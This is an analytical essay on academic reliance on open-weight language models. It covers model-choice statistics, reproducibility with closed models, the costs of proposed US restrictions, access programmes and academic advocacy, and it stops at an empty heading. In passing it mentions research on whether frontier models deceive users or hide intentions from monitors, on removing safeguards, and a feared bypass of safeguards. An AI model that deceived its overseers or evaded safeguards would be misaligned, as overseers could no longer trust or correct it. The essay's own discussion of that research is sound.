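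Evidence from software engineering suggests that the newest research groups may rely on open models less than others do. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues, 2026) classified 456 papers on language models from the field's leading conference between 2023 and 2026. In the main research track, 21.2% relied entirely on commercial models, compared with 40.5% in the track for industrial practice. But in 2026, papers involving institutions new to the conference relied entirely on commercial models more often (28.8%) than papers from established ones (18.4%). A group that is just starting may find it easier to open an API account than to set up its own GPUs, even though open weights are usually described as a help to those with few resources. However, more than a third of the newcomers working on language models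 were companies rather than academic groups.

### Why researchers choose open models

Dunivin argues that scientists choose open models much more because of what is available where they work than because they are committed to openness. Dunivin compares papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution with papers that had no visible link to China. After adjusting for date and research field, the chance that a paper using a single model family used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026 was 37.1% in the Chinese group and 9.2% in the other. For open-weight models from elsewhere, the chances were 15.0% and 18.5%. A stronger commitment to openness among researchers in China should also increase their use of models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, but they use non-Chinese open models slightly less than others do.

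Scientists don't adopt a model just because its weights are public. It also has to be good and cheap. Llama's share of single-family papers, for example, fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, although anyone can still download it. Mistral's share was 0.8%.

The argument is strong but isn't conclusive. A researcher in Beijing who cares a lot about openness would still have good reasons to prefer Qwen to Llama, such as better Chinese. Dunivin acknowledges that the data can't separate motives like price, performance and language. The data also lack the authors' country for about 60% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. And papers without a link to China contributed 40% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023.

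The national difference seems solid. Williams and colleagues also found it in software engineering, where 34.7% of papers written only by American institutions relied entirely on commercial models, compared with 9.9% of those written only by Chinese institutions. Why a scientist chose a model also makes little difference to what they would lose if it were no longer available. Someone who picked Qwen because it was cheap has still built experiments around it, and future versions depend on decisions made in Hangzhou and Beijing.

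### Are closed models good enough for science?

An open model may be better for science even where a closed one could do the job. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research that draws conclusions about language models.

Academics object to closed models partly because the models change. The company can update a model without announcing it, and eventually retires it. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that guarantees lasting access to old versions. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can continue to use that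 version.

Unannounced changes and retirements affect every study that evaluates or compares closed models, but some studies remain useful despite them. If a team saves its prompts, the replies and the date, other researchers can check the analysis, and the result remains a record of what the product did at the time. Opinion polls have the same limitation, and social scientists still learn from them. The problem is serious for the many papers that draw conclusions about how a model will behave in future or how language models behave in general.

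A closed product also contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product does arithmetic better than an open model, the calculator may be the reason. Such additions undermine conclusions about the language model, but they don't matter to someone studying the product. A researcher who wants to know whether patients trust ChatGPT's advice, for example, has to use ChatGPT. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research of this kind, for showing that some AI system can do a task at all, and for producing results that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs.

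They also object that closed models provide too little information. For example, a researcher can test a model's grasp of the physical world with a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. The test is whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word. An open-weight model provides the probability of every possible next word, while a closed one usually provides only the word it picked. Asking the closed model which word makes more sense is a different test, because the result also depends on how well it answers questions.

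This objection rules out closed models for studies of a model's internals, but many other studies need only the text a model produces. Researchers can also partly work around the lack of access. Michaelov and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a task where researchers need to know how confident a model is, and most ways of estimating confidence use the model's probabilities. But Miller and colleagues describe a team that estimated closed models' confidence by prompting them repeatedly and combining the answers. This method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to the model, although the team said access to the probabilities would have helped.

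The case for open models is weakest when researchers want to study the most capable systems. Michaelov and colleagues hold that better reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model. But a team that wants to know whether frontier models deceive their users can't find out by testing a model with eight billion weights. It may have to choose between reliable results from a small open model and less reliable results from the closed frontier model it wants to understand. The largest open-weight models come much closer to the frontier, but few academics have the hardware to run them.

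Open weights don't remove every doubt, either. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization, and nobody can check without the data. The developers of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of research models, publish their training data as well as the weights, but none of the eight popular families that Miller and colleagues studied has public pre-training data. Dunivin also points out that other researchers may have no incentive to repeat an experiment even when they can.

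### Teaching and campus services

The City University of New York (CUNY) has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses. The CUNY AI Lab runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models and gives price as a main reason. In July 2026, the leading closed models cost $12 to $30 per million output tokens, while the open models the lab uses cost $0.87 to $4.40. On a fixed budget, lower prices let more teachers and students take part. The lab gives up little quality, at least on standard tests. The best open model it uses, GLM-5.2, scored 91.2 on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best closed model scored 94.3.

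The lab buys access to these models through Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter instead of running them on its own computers, so students use them much as they would use a closed model. The university benefits indirectly from open weights, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to the same model. That keeps prices down and lets the lab change supplier without changing the model.

A course on how language models work needs open weights, because students have to be able to inspect and change a model's parts. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights and runs on an ordinary laptop. A student can train it on new text, or switch off part of a layer and see what goes wrong. An API allows limited fine-tuning at best. Nobody seems to have counted how many courses use open weights this way.

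Interviews in Bangladesh suggest what students miss without practical work. Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) spoke to 59 students, lecturers and software professionals for *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*. One student had learned to derive by hand the algorithm that trains neural networks but had never trained one, so lacked the intuition that comes from "seeing models learn and fail in practice". A junior developer who had used only personal laptops as a student missed a deadline at work, and the company had to bring in someone with more experience.

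Students and lecturers told Sultana and colleagues that they lacked GPUs, lab space, modern computers and training for teachers. The students could have downloaded model weights for free, and small models would have allowed some practical work. But larger models are of little use to a department that can't run them, even if the weights are public.

### Papers, citations and theses

Academics build careers on papers that other researchers cite, and some of the most influential recent ones needed a model the researchers could alter. In 2021, researchers at Stanford introduced prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. They demonstrated it on GPT-2, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations. In 2022, another university team used GPT-2 to demonstrate a way to calculate attention faster and with less memory.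 Attention is the step in which a model weighs earlier words to predict the next one. That team's paper has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in Miller and colleagues' sample use the method.

These cases show how much a scientist can gain from open weights, but they are exceptional. Miller and colleagues looked only at highly cited papers, and most papers on open models attract far less attention.

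Stable access may matter more to a doctoral student than citations. A thesis takes years, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning API twice while Miller and colleagues worked on their study, most recently cutting the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Cost is also a worry. Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of 57 software-engineering authors were unsure whether they could keep paying for experiments on commercial models. Running a downloaded model also costs money, but the developer can't withdraw the copy or raise its price halfway through a thesis.

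Peer review could make open models even more important. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language-technology conferences, already advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues go further and recommend that drawing conclusions from a closed model without addressing the problems they describe be grounds for rejecting a paper. If reviewers adopted that standard, many researchers who study language models would need open weights to get published.

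Academics also benefit from better open models. Trišović and colleagues found that, since 2020, papers using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for year and field. This doesn't show that larger models cause the extra citations, because well-funded groups can afford larger models and may attract more attention anyway. Model size, year and field together also explained only about 14% of the variation in citations. Still, ambitious researchers have reason to want continued releases of better open models.

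Successful researchers may also leave academia. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. According to the study's model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years into theirs with average citations. A young scientist may therefore build a reputation using open models and then join a company that has its own models.

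### Reliance on published methods

Academics also rely on companies to explain how they build models. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone which data the developer chose or which ideas it tried and abandoned. A published method can be useful even without the weights, because other researchers can try it on a small model.

One project often uses both open models and published methods. A team in Miller and colleagues' sample fine-tuned models from Meta and Mistral to make them better at searching for information. To fit the work onto its GPUs, the team used Microsoft software that divides the memory needed for training among several chips, along with the attention method that university researchers had published in 2022. Without the published methods, the team would have needed more hardware to do the same work.

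For years, companies published much of what they learned, partly because this helped them hire. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that companies had attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Universities then built on the published results. After ChatGPT succeeded, the leading companies began asking employees to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

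Disclosure about the models themselves has declined since then. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of weights, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest recent models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported on another study, which found that AI companies were withholding key information.

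The figures on research papers are harder to interpret. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers funded by companies, whoever wrote them, rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. It has since declined by 14%, which probably means to between 9% and 10%.

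Neither decline necessarily means that companies publish fewer papers, because their share also falls when academics publish more. The figures also combine the few companies that train frontier models with many that don't. In software engineering, companies' share has fallen only slightly. They took part in 20.5% of the main conference's research papers between 2019 and 2022 and about 19% between 2023 and 2026, based on counts from Williams and colleagues. In the later period, they took part in 23.4% of papers on language models and 16.9% of other papers.

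What companies publish matters more than how much they publish. Papers with industry authors now document their experiments better than they used to, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the industry papers still being published may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. A company can publish many such papers and still keep secret how it trained its best model. AI researchers have engaged more with company-funded work since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, even as that work's share of papers has shrunk.

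Open weights make up for some of this secrecy. A developer that wants others to run its model has to reveal the architecture, meaning how the layers fit together and what each one calculates. Researchers can then experiment on the finished model to test ideas about how it works. They can't recover the training data or the full training procedure this way, so to study how training shaped a model, they depend on the few developers that publish those as well.

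## What would restrictions cost academics, and what could replace open weights?

How much a restriction would harm academic research depends on which models it covers, how long it lasts, and whether it applies to copies researchers have already downloaded. It also depends on how easily a scientist can switch to another model. Someone who has spent two years mapping Qwen's internal calculations would have to start again, but many other users of Qwen would lose little.

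### A US ban on Chinese open-weight models

In the first half of 2026, according to Dunivin, 44.0% of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use. Together, these shares imply that about 27% of single-family papers, or roughly 4,300, used a Chinese open-weight model.

Many of those papers come from China, where a US ban would not apply. Among papers with no observed link to China, the share was 9.2% after adjusting for date and field. It was 15.4% among papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name but no recorded Chinese institution. Weighting these two groups by their size in the sample gives about 10% for research outside China.

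The 27% and the 9.2% are not directly comparable, because the 9.2% comes only from papers for which Dunivin could identify an author's country. Only 35.8% of the 2026 papers in that subset used an open-weight model. Papers that used Qwen were especially likely to lack an identifiable author country, so 9.2% is probably too low. It also covers Germany and India, not just the United States. A reasonable guess is that a ban would affect a tenth of American single-family papers, or somewhat more.

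Papers that compare several families are more exposed to a ban. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the 29,000 such papers from the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek in 26.2%, though these figures include papers from China. Without Qwen, an American team could still compare other families, but it couldn't check whether its finding holds for one of the most widely used ones, or repeat a Chinese team's experiment on Qwen. Kimi, which set off the talk of a ban, appeared in only 4.8% of these papers and 0.1% of single-family ones. Its share will probably rise, because papers appear months after the experiments, but up to June 2026 losing Kimi alone would have done very little harm to science.

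The damage also depends on the form of the restriction. The disclosure rule that officials discussed in November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, would have almost no effect on scientists even if it covered universities, because scientists normally name their models in their papers. A ban on new downloads would let a doctoral student finish a thesis that uses a model already on the university's computers, but a ban on use would stop that thesis and keep other American researchers from checking published results that depend on Qwen.

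Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for individuals, but universities are easier to police. They have legal departments and federal grants to lose, and their researchers publish exactly which models they used, so academics would probably obey a ban even if criminals ignored it.

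Even a university that wanted to comply might struggle to find every Chinese model it used. As the House Homeland Security Committee warned, people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A hospital researcher who downloads a medical model from another university may not know that it was built from Qwen.

Researchers who had to switch would have American alternatives, but few scientists use them now. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 8.6% used Meta's Llama, 1.9% Google's Gemma and 0.7% OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The House committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance the market demands. They were writing about businesses, but scientists choose models for similar reasons. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes a categorical ban partly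 because American scientists and startups regularly use open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics who moved to closed models would then buy from companies with less competition.

### How fast downloaded models age

Model files stored on a university's computers keep working, but they become less useful as better models appear. Llama's decline gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. Among papers that used several model families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would halve in three to four years. Mistral's share fell proportionally faster, from 20.6% to 12.1%.

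Llama's decline is an imperfect measure of how quickly a model ages. Meta released newer versions during the period, so any single version probably declined faster than the family did. Some of the decline also reflects the rise of Qwen, which a ban would take away from American scientists. They might then use an old Llama for longer only because they had nothing better.

Some research can use old models for many years. GPT-2 was three years old when a university team used it to demonstrate faster attention in 2022. Studies of what AI can currently do depend much more on recent models. Testing a model from 2024 shows very little about whether the models of 2026 can write a working exploit or hide their intentions from a monitor.

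A ban would therefore do limited harm in its first year, unless it also covered existing copies, and more each year after that. If Beijing stopped the release of new models, researchers outside China would face the same gradual loss, but they could legally keep using the old ones.

### A threshold for government review

Most of the models in the sample that Miller and colleagues studied have between 7 and 70 billion weights, well below the frontier. A threshold set by training compute would miss nearly all of them. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), a model with 7 billion weights would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, and one with 70 billion would need about 24 trillion. The EU imposes extra duties on developers whose models cross that line, but doesn't ban the models. A review threshold might be set at a similar level.

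Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would exceed the threshold. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Few academics could run it anyway. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running it takes at least eight H100s, or about $200,000 of GPUs, even with each weight stored in one byte instead of two. Fine-tuning all its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would require 41 H100s costing about $1 million. A typical academic has about four GPUs, and they are rarely H100s.

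However, training compute is a poor guide to which models academics can use. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so training it took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It would fall below the threshold, but running it requires about $256,000 worth of GPUs.

The indirect losses could be larger. Researchers with little hardware often work on small models derived from large ones. DeepSeek, for example, published reduced versions of its R1 reasoning model, some of which run on a single GPU or a personal computer. A developer that couldn't publish a large model might still publish small versions of it, but other researchers could no longer make their own. Some of the best methods for shrinking a model train the small one on the large one's internal numbers as well as its text, which requires the weights.

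A fixed threshold would also cover more models over time. Working back from Grok 4, and assuming training compute grew fivefold a year, I estimate that the frontier was roughly 10²⁵ operations in early 2023. By 2026 it was probably more than a hundred times higher, and a mid-sized model trained on a lot of data could exceed a 10²⁵ threshold. Unless lawmakers raised it regularly, a rule written for the most powerful models would eventually cover ordinary research models, though the smallest would stay exempt for a long time.

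A threshold based on capability could reach small models much sooner, since distillation can make a small model good at one dangerous task. The effect on researchers would depend on what happens to models above the threshold. If reviewers usually approved a model within 30 days, scientists would barely notice. If reviewers insisted on safeguards that users can't remove, hardly any open-weight model could pass today, and the review would amount to a ban on open-weight models above the threshold.

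Restrictions would hurt most the relatively few researchers who study the strongest open models, including those who measure how easily safeguards can be removed or look inside capable models for signs of deception. Governments need these results to decide what the threshold should be. Governments would also have to decide what happens when an academic fine-tunes a large model that has passed review and wants to publish the new weights. If each altered version needed its own review, many small research groups would probably stop publishing theirs.

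### Delayed release

Under a fixed delay, academics would still get every model, but later. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. If every developer had to wait that long, academics would stay nine months behind where they would otherwise be, whereas under a ban they would fall another month behind every month.

A biologist who uses a three-year-old model would hardly be affected. A student comparing the latest language models would have to work with the previous generation, while the developer's own researchers could study the new one and publish first. A company could also sell a model to millions of people through its API for nine months before any independent researcher could examine its weights.

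Giving vetted researchers the weights early would solve much of this problem. But the developer or the government would have to choose the researchers, and a well-known laboratory would be more likely to get access than a small college. Each additional copy also makes a leak more likely, so few researchers would probably be chosen.

A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time, for example to fix the software flaws that the model can find. If testers found a serious danger in the eighth month, the government would have good reason to extend the delay. Academics who planned research around getting one of the most capable models on schedule would therefore be taking a risk.

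### Which uses could survive without the weights?

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early case for alternatives to open release. They accepted that openness had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development. But they argued that the risks of openly releasing some near-future models might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release those models openly, at least at first. They looked for other ways to achieve the benefits of open release, which include outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control.

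For academics, a substitute for open weights has to support the seven uses that Miller and colleagues identified. In the table below, the company access column is based on their assessment, and the other two columns are based on how each substitute works.

| Use | Access through a company's API | Remote access to a model's internals | Public computing and a public open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
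| Fine-tuning | Limited | Partly, if the host allows training | Yes |
| Examination | Very limited | Yes | Yes |
| Compression | No | Tests only, since the smaller model can't leave the server | Yes |
| Modification | No | Partly | Yes |
| Continued pre-training | No | Unlikely, because it takes so much computing | Yes, with enough GPUs |
| Combination | No | Only with models on the same server | Yes |
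| Hardware benchmarking | No | No | Yes |

The last column looks best, but it describes work on a different model. A scientist can't learn how a restricted model behaves by studying a public one.

### Access through companies

AI companies already offer academics free or discounted access. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 seats for verified scientific research groups. These programmes mostly provide user accounts or API credits, so researchers can send prompts but can't do most of the work listed in the table.

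Academics who win an award from an access programme may not be able to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten access programmes, six of them run by frontier AI companies, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether recipients used it. For eight or nine, the public terms didn't make clear how a recipient could use the award as intended without further action by the university.

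That last figure is uncertain because an AI model did the coding in two passes that agreed only weakly on this question, and because the count includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for universities but found only three across all ten programmes.

Lavinda, a chemist, also describes waiting for permission to use 25 seats that a company had awarded the research group. The university required a review of any AI product, even a free one, so Lavinda asked to use the seats with supervised students and only public or unrestricted data. The request received a ticket but no substantive answer in the following 18 days. The university didn't refuse, and it may have replied later. One slow request can't show how common the problem is, but a university with an established approval process could probably have used the same award much sooner.

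Lavinda's request also excluded confidential data, which many medical researchers need. Miller and colleagues suggest that open models are a strong alternative in medicine, where privacy concerns may rule out using an API. They describe SkinGPT-4, a system for diagnosing skin diseases that researchers built by connecting an image model to an open language model. Lawfare similarly describes a company that investigated a cyberattack with an open-weight model on its own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave them.

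API access has also become less useful for fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which Miller and colleagues used as their benchmark for what closed models allow. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a notice quoted on the company's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. They can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying versions. Other companies may still offer fine-tuning, but a researcher who had planned a long project around OpenAI's service would have to move it.

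### The suspension of June 2026

Governments can also cut off access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

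The government feared attackers could bypass the safeguards on the models. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier companies. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the same standard would be even harder to meet for open-weight models.

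The suspension ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return for a calmer relationship, Anthropic said it would give the government early access to frontier models for testing.

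The episode lasted 18 days, which most research projects can survive. A half-finished experiment could have been harder to resume, and a team with a conference deadline in June would have had to switch models or miss it. Nobody could know on 12 June that access would return so soon. Someone with downloaded weights could have carried on unless a government prohibited their use.

Orders that restrict access to a model by nationality are especially awkward for universities. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that such controls can apply when foreign employees, contractors or affiliates use a model directly or indirectly, including through automated software. American AI laboratories have many foreign doctoral students. A professor would have to bar them from the model and every tool that relied on it, or stop the whole group from using it. Anthropic, which has far more staff and money than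 a research group, chose to cut off access for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality.

### Studying a model's internals from a distance

Structured access could allow much more than today's APIs do. A researcher would send a small program to a server that holds the model. The program might read the intermediate numbers from the twentieth layer, or change some of them and record how the model's answer changes. The server would run the model and return the results, but the weights would stay on the server.

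The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, already works this way with open models. Researchers don't have to buy the $200,000 of GPUs that a very large model needs, and several groups can share the same copy of the model. For a researcher who wants to study a model's internals but has only a laptop, this may be more useful than the weights themselves.

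Although the service replaces the researcher's hardware, it still needs developers to publish model weights, so a ban or a strict threshold would leave it with an ageing collection. A developer could instead lend the service a closed model's weights under contract. Researchers could then study a model too dangerous to publish, and a body other than the developer could decide who gets access.

Miller and colleagues note that wider access through APIs would help researchers but could expose valuable intellectual property, so developers have an incentive to keep access narrow. A government could pay for researchers' access or require it as a condition of selling the most capable models. Someone would still have to screen researchers and check that their programs didn't copy too much of the model.

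Remote access also can't guarantee that a model will remain available. A laboratory can repeat an experiment years later only if the host keeps the same version running, which costs money even when few people use it. A contract could oblige the host to store the weights for ten years and load them on request. Without such a contract, remote studies of a model's internals would have the same replication problem as other research on closed models.

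### Public computing and public models

More computing power would help academics use existing open models and train their own. The main American effort to provide it is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on shared machines. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run NAIRR. The centre is still working out how a permanent version will operate. The award that funds ACCESS, an older programme that shares national computers among more than 2,000 institutions, is due to end in 2027.

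These sums are small compared with what companies spend. The whole $35 million would buy 1,400 H100s at $25,000 each, which is less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Research-intensive universities also use most of the computing time on the shared systems.

Still, public institutions can train models of the size that academics use most. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, and trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger version takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy the whole Texas A&M machine for at least 48 days, and in practice probably several months. A country or a group of universities could train a model like this every year or two.

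For some research, public models are better than commercial ones. Ai2, the non-profit institute in Seattle that develops OLMo and receives some public money, publishes the training data and copies of the model from different points in training. Researchers can use these to see when an ability appears and look for the data that produced it. Miller and colleagues note that researchers can study a model's biases and weaknesses more deeply with open, documented data than with weights alone.

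Few scientists choose public models when they have a choice. In Dunivin's data for 2026, open-weight families outside the leading seven, including academic and older models, together accounted for only 7.0% of single-family papers, less than a third of Qwen's share. A restriction would push more researchers towards public models. Better funding could reduce what they lose by switching, but it would have to continue, because a model becomes outdated within a few years.

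Public funding also can't replace the most capable open models if governments restrict models based on capability. A publicly funded model equally able to build cyber exploits would be just as dangerous to publish. Publicly funded models can replace those lost because of bans based on country of origin or because commercial developers stop publishing. To study models above a capability threshold, academics would need structured access, which companies have little reason to offer unless governments require it.

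## What have academics argued about open release?

Academics have argued about open weights since at least 2023, in joint statements, research papers, op-eds and comments to governments. Company employees and non-profit staff also signed most of these documents. In 2026, several defenders of open release and researchers who want to limit it wrote a paper together about its risks.

### The case against restrictions

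Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* began collecting signatures in October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, and eventually had 1,821. About a fifth of the 82 signatories it displays were at universities, including Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Others worked for companies that publish open models, such as Meta and Mistral. The signatories asked governments to make openness a global priority, but they proposed no specific rule and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. They mentioned independent research as a way to understand AI's harms, but did not describe it as something they needed themselves.

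Academics' main argument was that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. This is true of a lot of software, because someone who finds a flaw can tell the developer, who then issues a fix. Scrutiny works less well for a dangerous capability in a published model, because an attacker who has the weights won't install the fix.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made a more careful case the following February in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Just over half of the 25 authors had academic posts, at Princeton, Stanford and MIT among others, and the rest came from organisations such as Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. The paper discussed researchers' needs at length. It argued that weights are essential for several kinds of research on how models work and how to make them safe, and that the safeguards on closed models can make a study impossible.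 For example, one team used a model to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. The authors also listed benefits for everyone else, including more competition and more say over how models behave. But they conceded that weights alone are not enough for some research, and they mainly asked for better evidence about the risks.

The US government was studying the same question at the time. Under an order from President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. In March, nearly 50 non-profits, AI companies and academic researchers wrote to the Commerce Secretary. They urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great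 caution" about regulating the publication of open models, Mozilla (2024) reported. The signatories included the Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments, according to APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*.

On 30 July, NTIA (2024) largely sided with them. The agency had considered restricting weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights. NTIA also wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence, which FedScoop reported could eventually lead to limits on access. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In August 2026, the White House exempted open models from its review of frontier models, which followed NTIA's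 advice against restrictions but passed up an obvious chance to monitor them.

Some academics who oppose restrictions have no obvious need for the weights. In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, 30 economists, nearly all at universities and including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, asked governments and companies to promote open-source AI instead of restricting it. They expected it to help new firms enter the market and to lower costs for non-profits, but didn't mention their own research. They compared open-source AI to encryption, which politicians once feared would help criminals but made online commerce possible. The signatories are experts on competition and growth, so their view of the benefits should be taken seriously. They said only that there is a vigorous debate about misuse.

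In June 2026, a week after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the government might regulate or ban open models next. Nathan Lambert works at a non-profit that builds open models, and Kevin Xu writes a technology newsletter. They argued that open source has long supported education, innovation and competition, and that AI does not change this. They described open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for startups, businesses and educational institutions. They conceded that the security implications of open models near the frontier are worth monitoring.

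Lambert and Xu rely heavily on the history of ordinary software. They quote the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This fits an operating system such as Linux, whose code programmers can read line by line, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Publishing the weights lets many more people test the model, but testing is a much weaker check than reading code.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, was the most explicit about what researchers need. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published in August, he agreed with the instinct behind July's industry letter but wanted much more than weights. Without the training data, he said, scientists can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different populations. He also wants universities to build leading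 models themselves, which would take far more public money than any current American programme offers. Academics disagree about how much training data a developer has to publish. The faculty who signed Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU OSAID Statement* (2024) endorsed a definition of open-source AI that makes allowances for copyright law and the difficulty of sharing huge datasets.

In September 2026, the Open Forum for AI, led by Carnegie Mellon, called for the United States to develop more open models. Its members include offices at Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, along with non-profits such as Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) gives competition, local control and lower costs as the reasons. The forum asked for investment and collaboration among industry, academia and government. All of this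 is compatible with banning the publication of a few very dangerous models.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, academics took sides on a California bill, SB 1047. It covered AI models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not ban open weights, but many academics thought it would discourage companies from releasing them.

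In August 2024, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had recently co-founded an AI company, argued in *Fortune* that a California AI bill would harm academic research because universities depend on models and data that others share. Faculty and students at the University of California and other universities in the state raised similar concerns in an open letter. In the same week as Li's article, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig urged California's leaders to pass the bill. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that the largest companies had already promised to do much of what it required.

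The bill would not have applied to anything academics built or to the models most of them used. Training even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took only about a third of the computing needed for the bill to cover it. Li also objected to the shutdown requirement because she expected developers to hesitate to build on programs they feared would be deleted. But amendments in June had already limited that requirement to copies under the developer's control.

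Her concern about liability was more serious. The original developer would have remained responsible for an altered version unless someone spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. A cautious company might therefore have kept its next large model closed. I don't think this would have harmed academic research much in the first few years, but the harm would have grown as more models crossed the threshold.

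Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows whether companies would have stopped publishing weights.

### Proposals to limit or grade release

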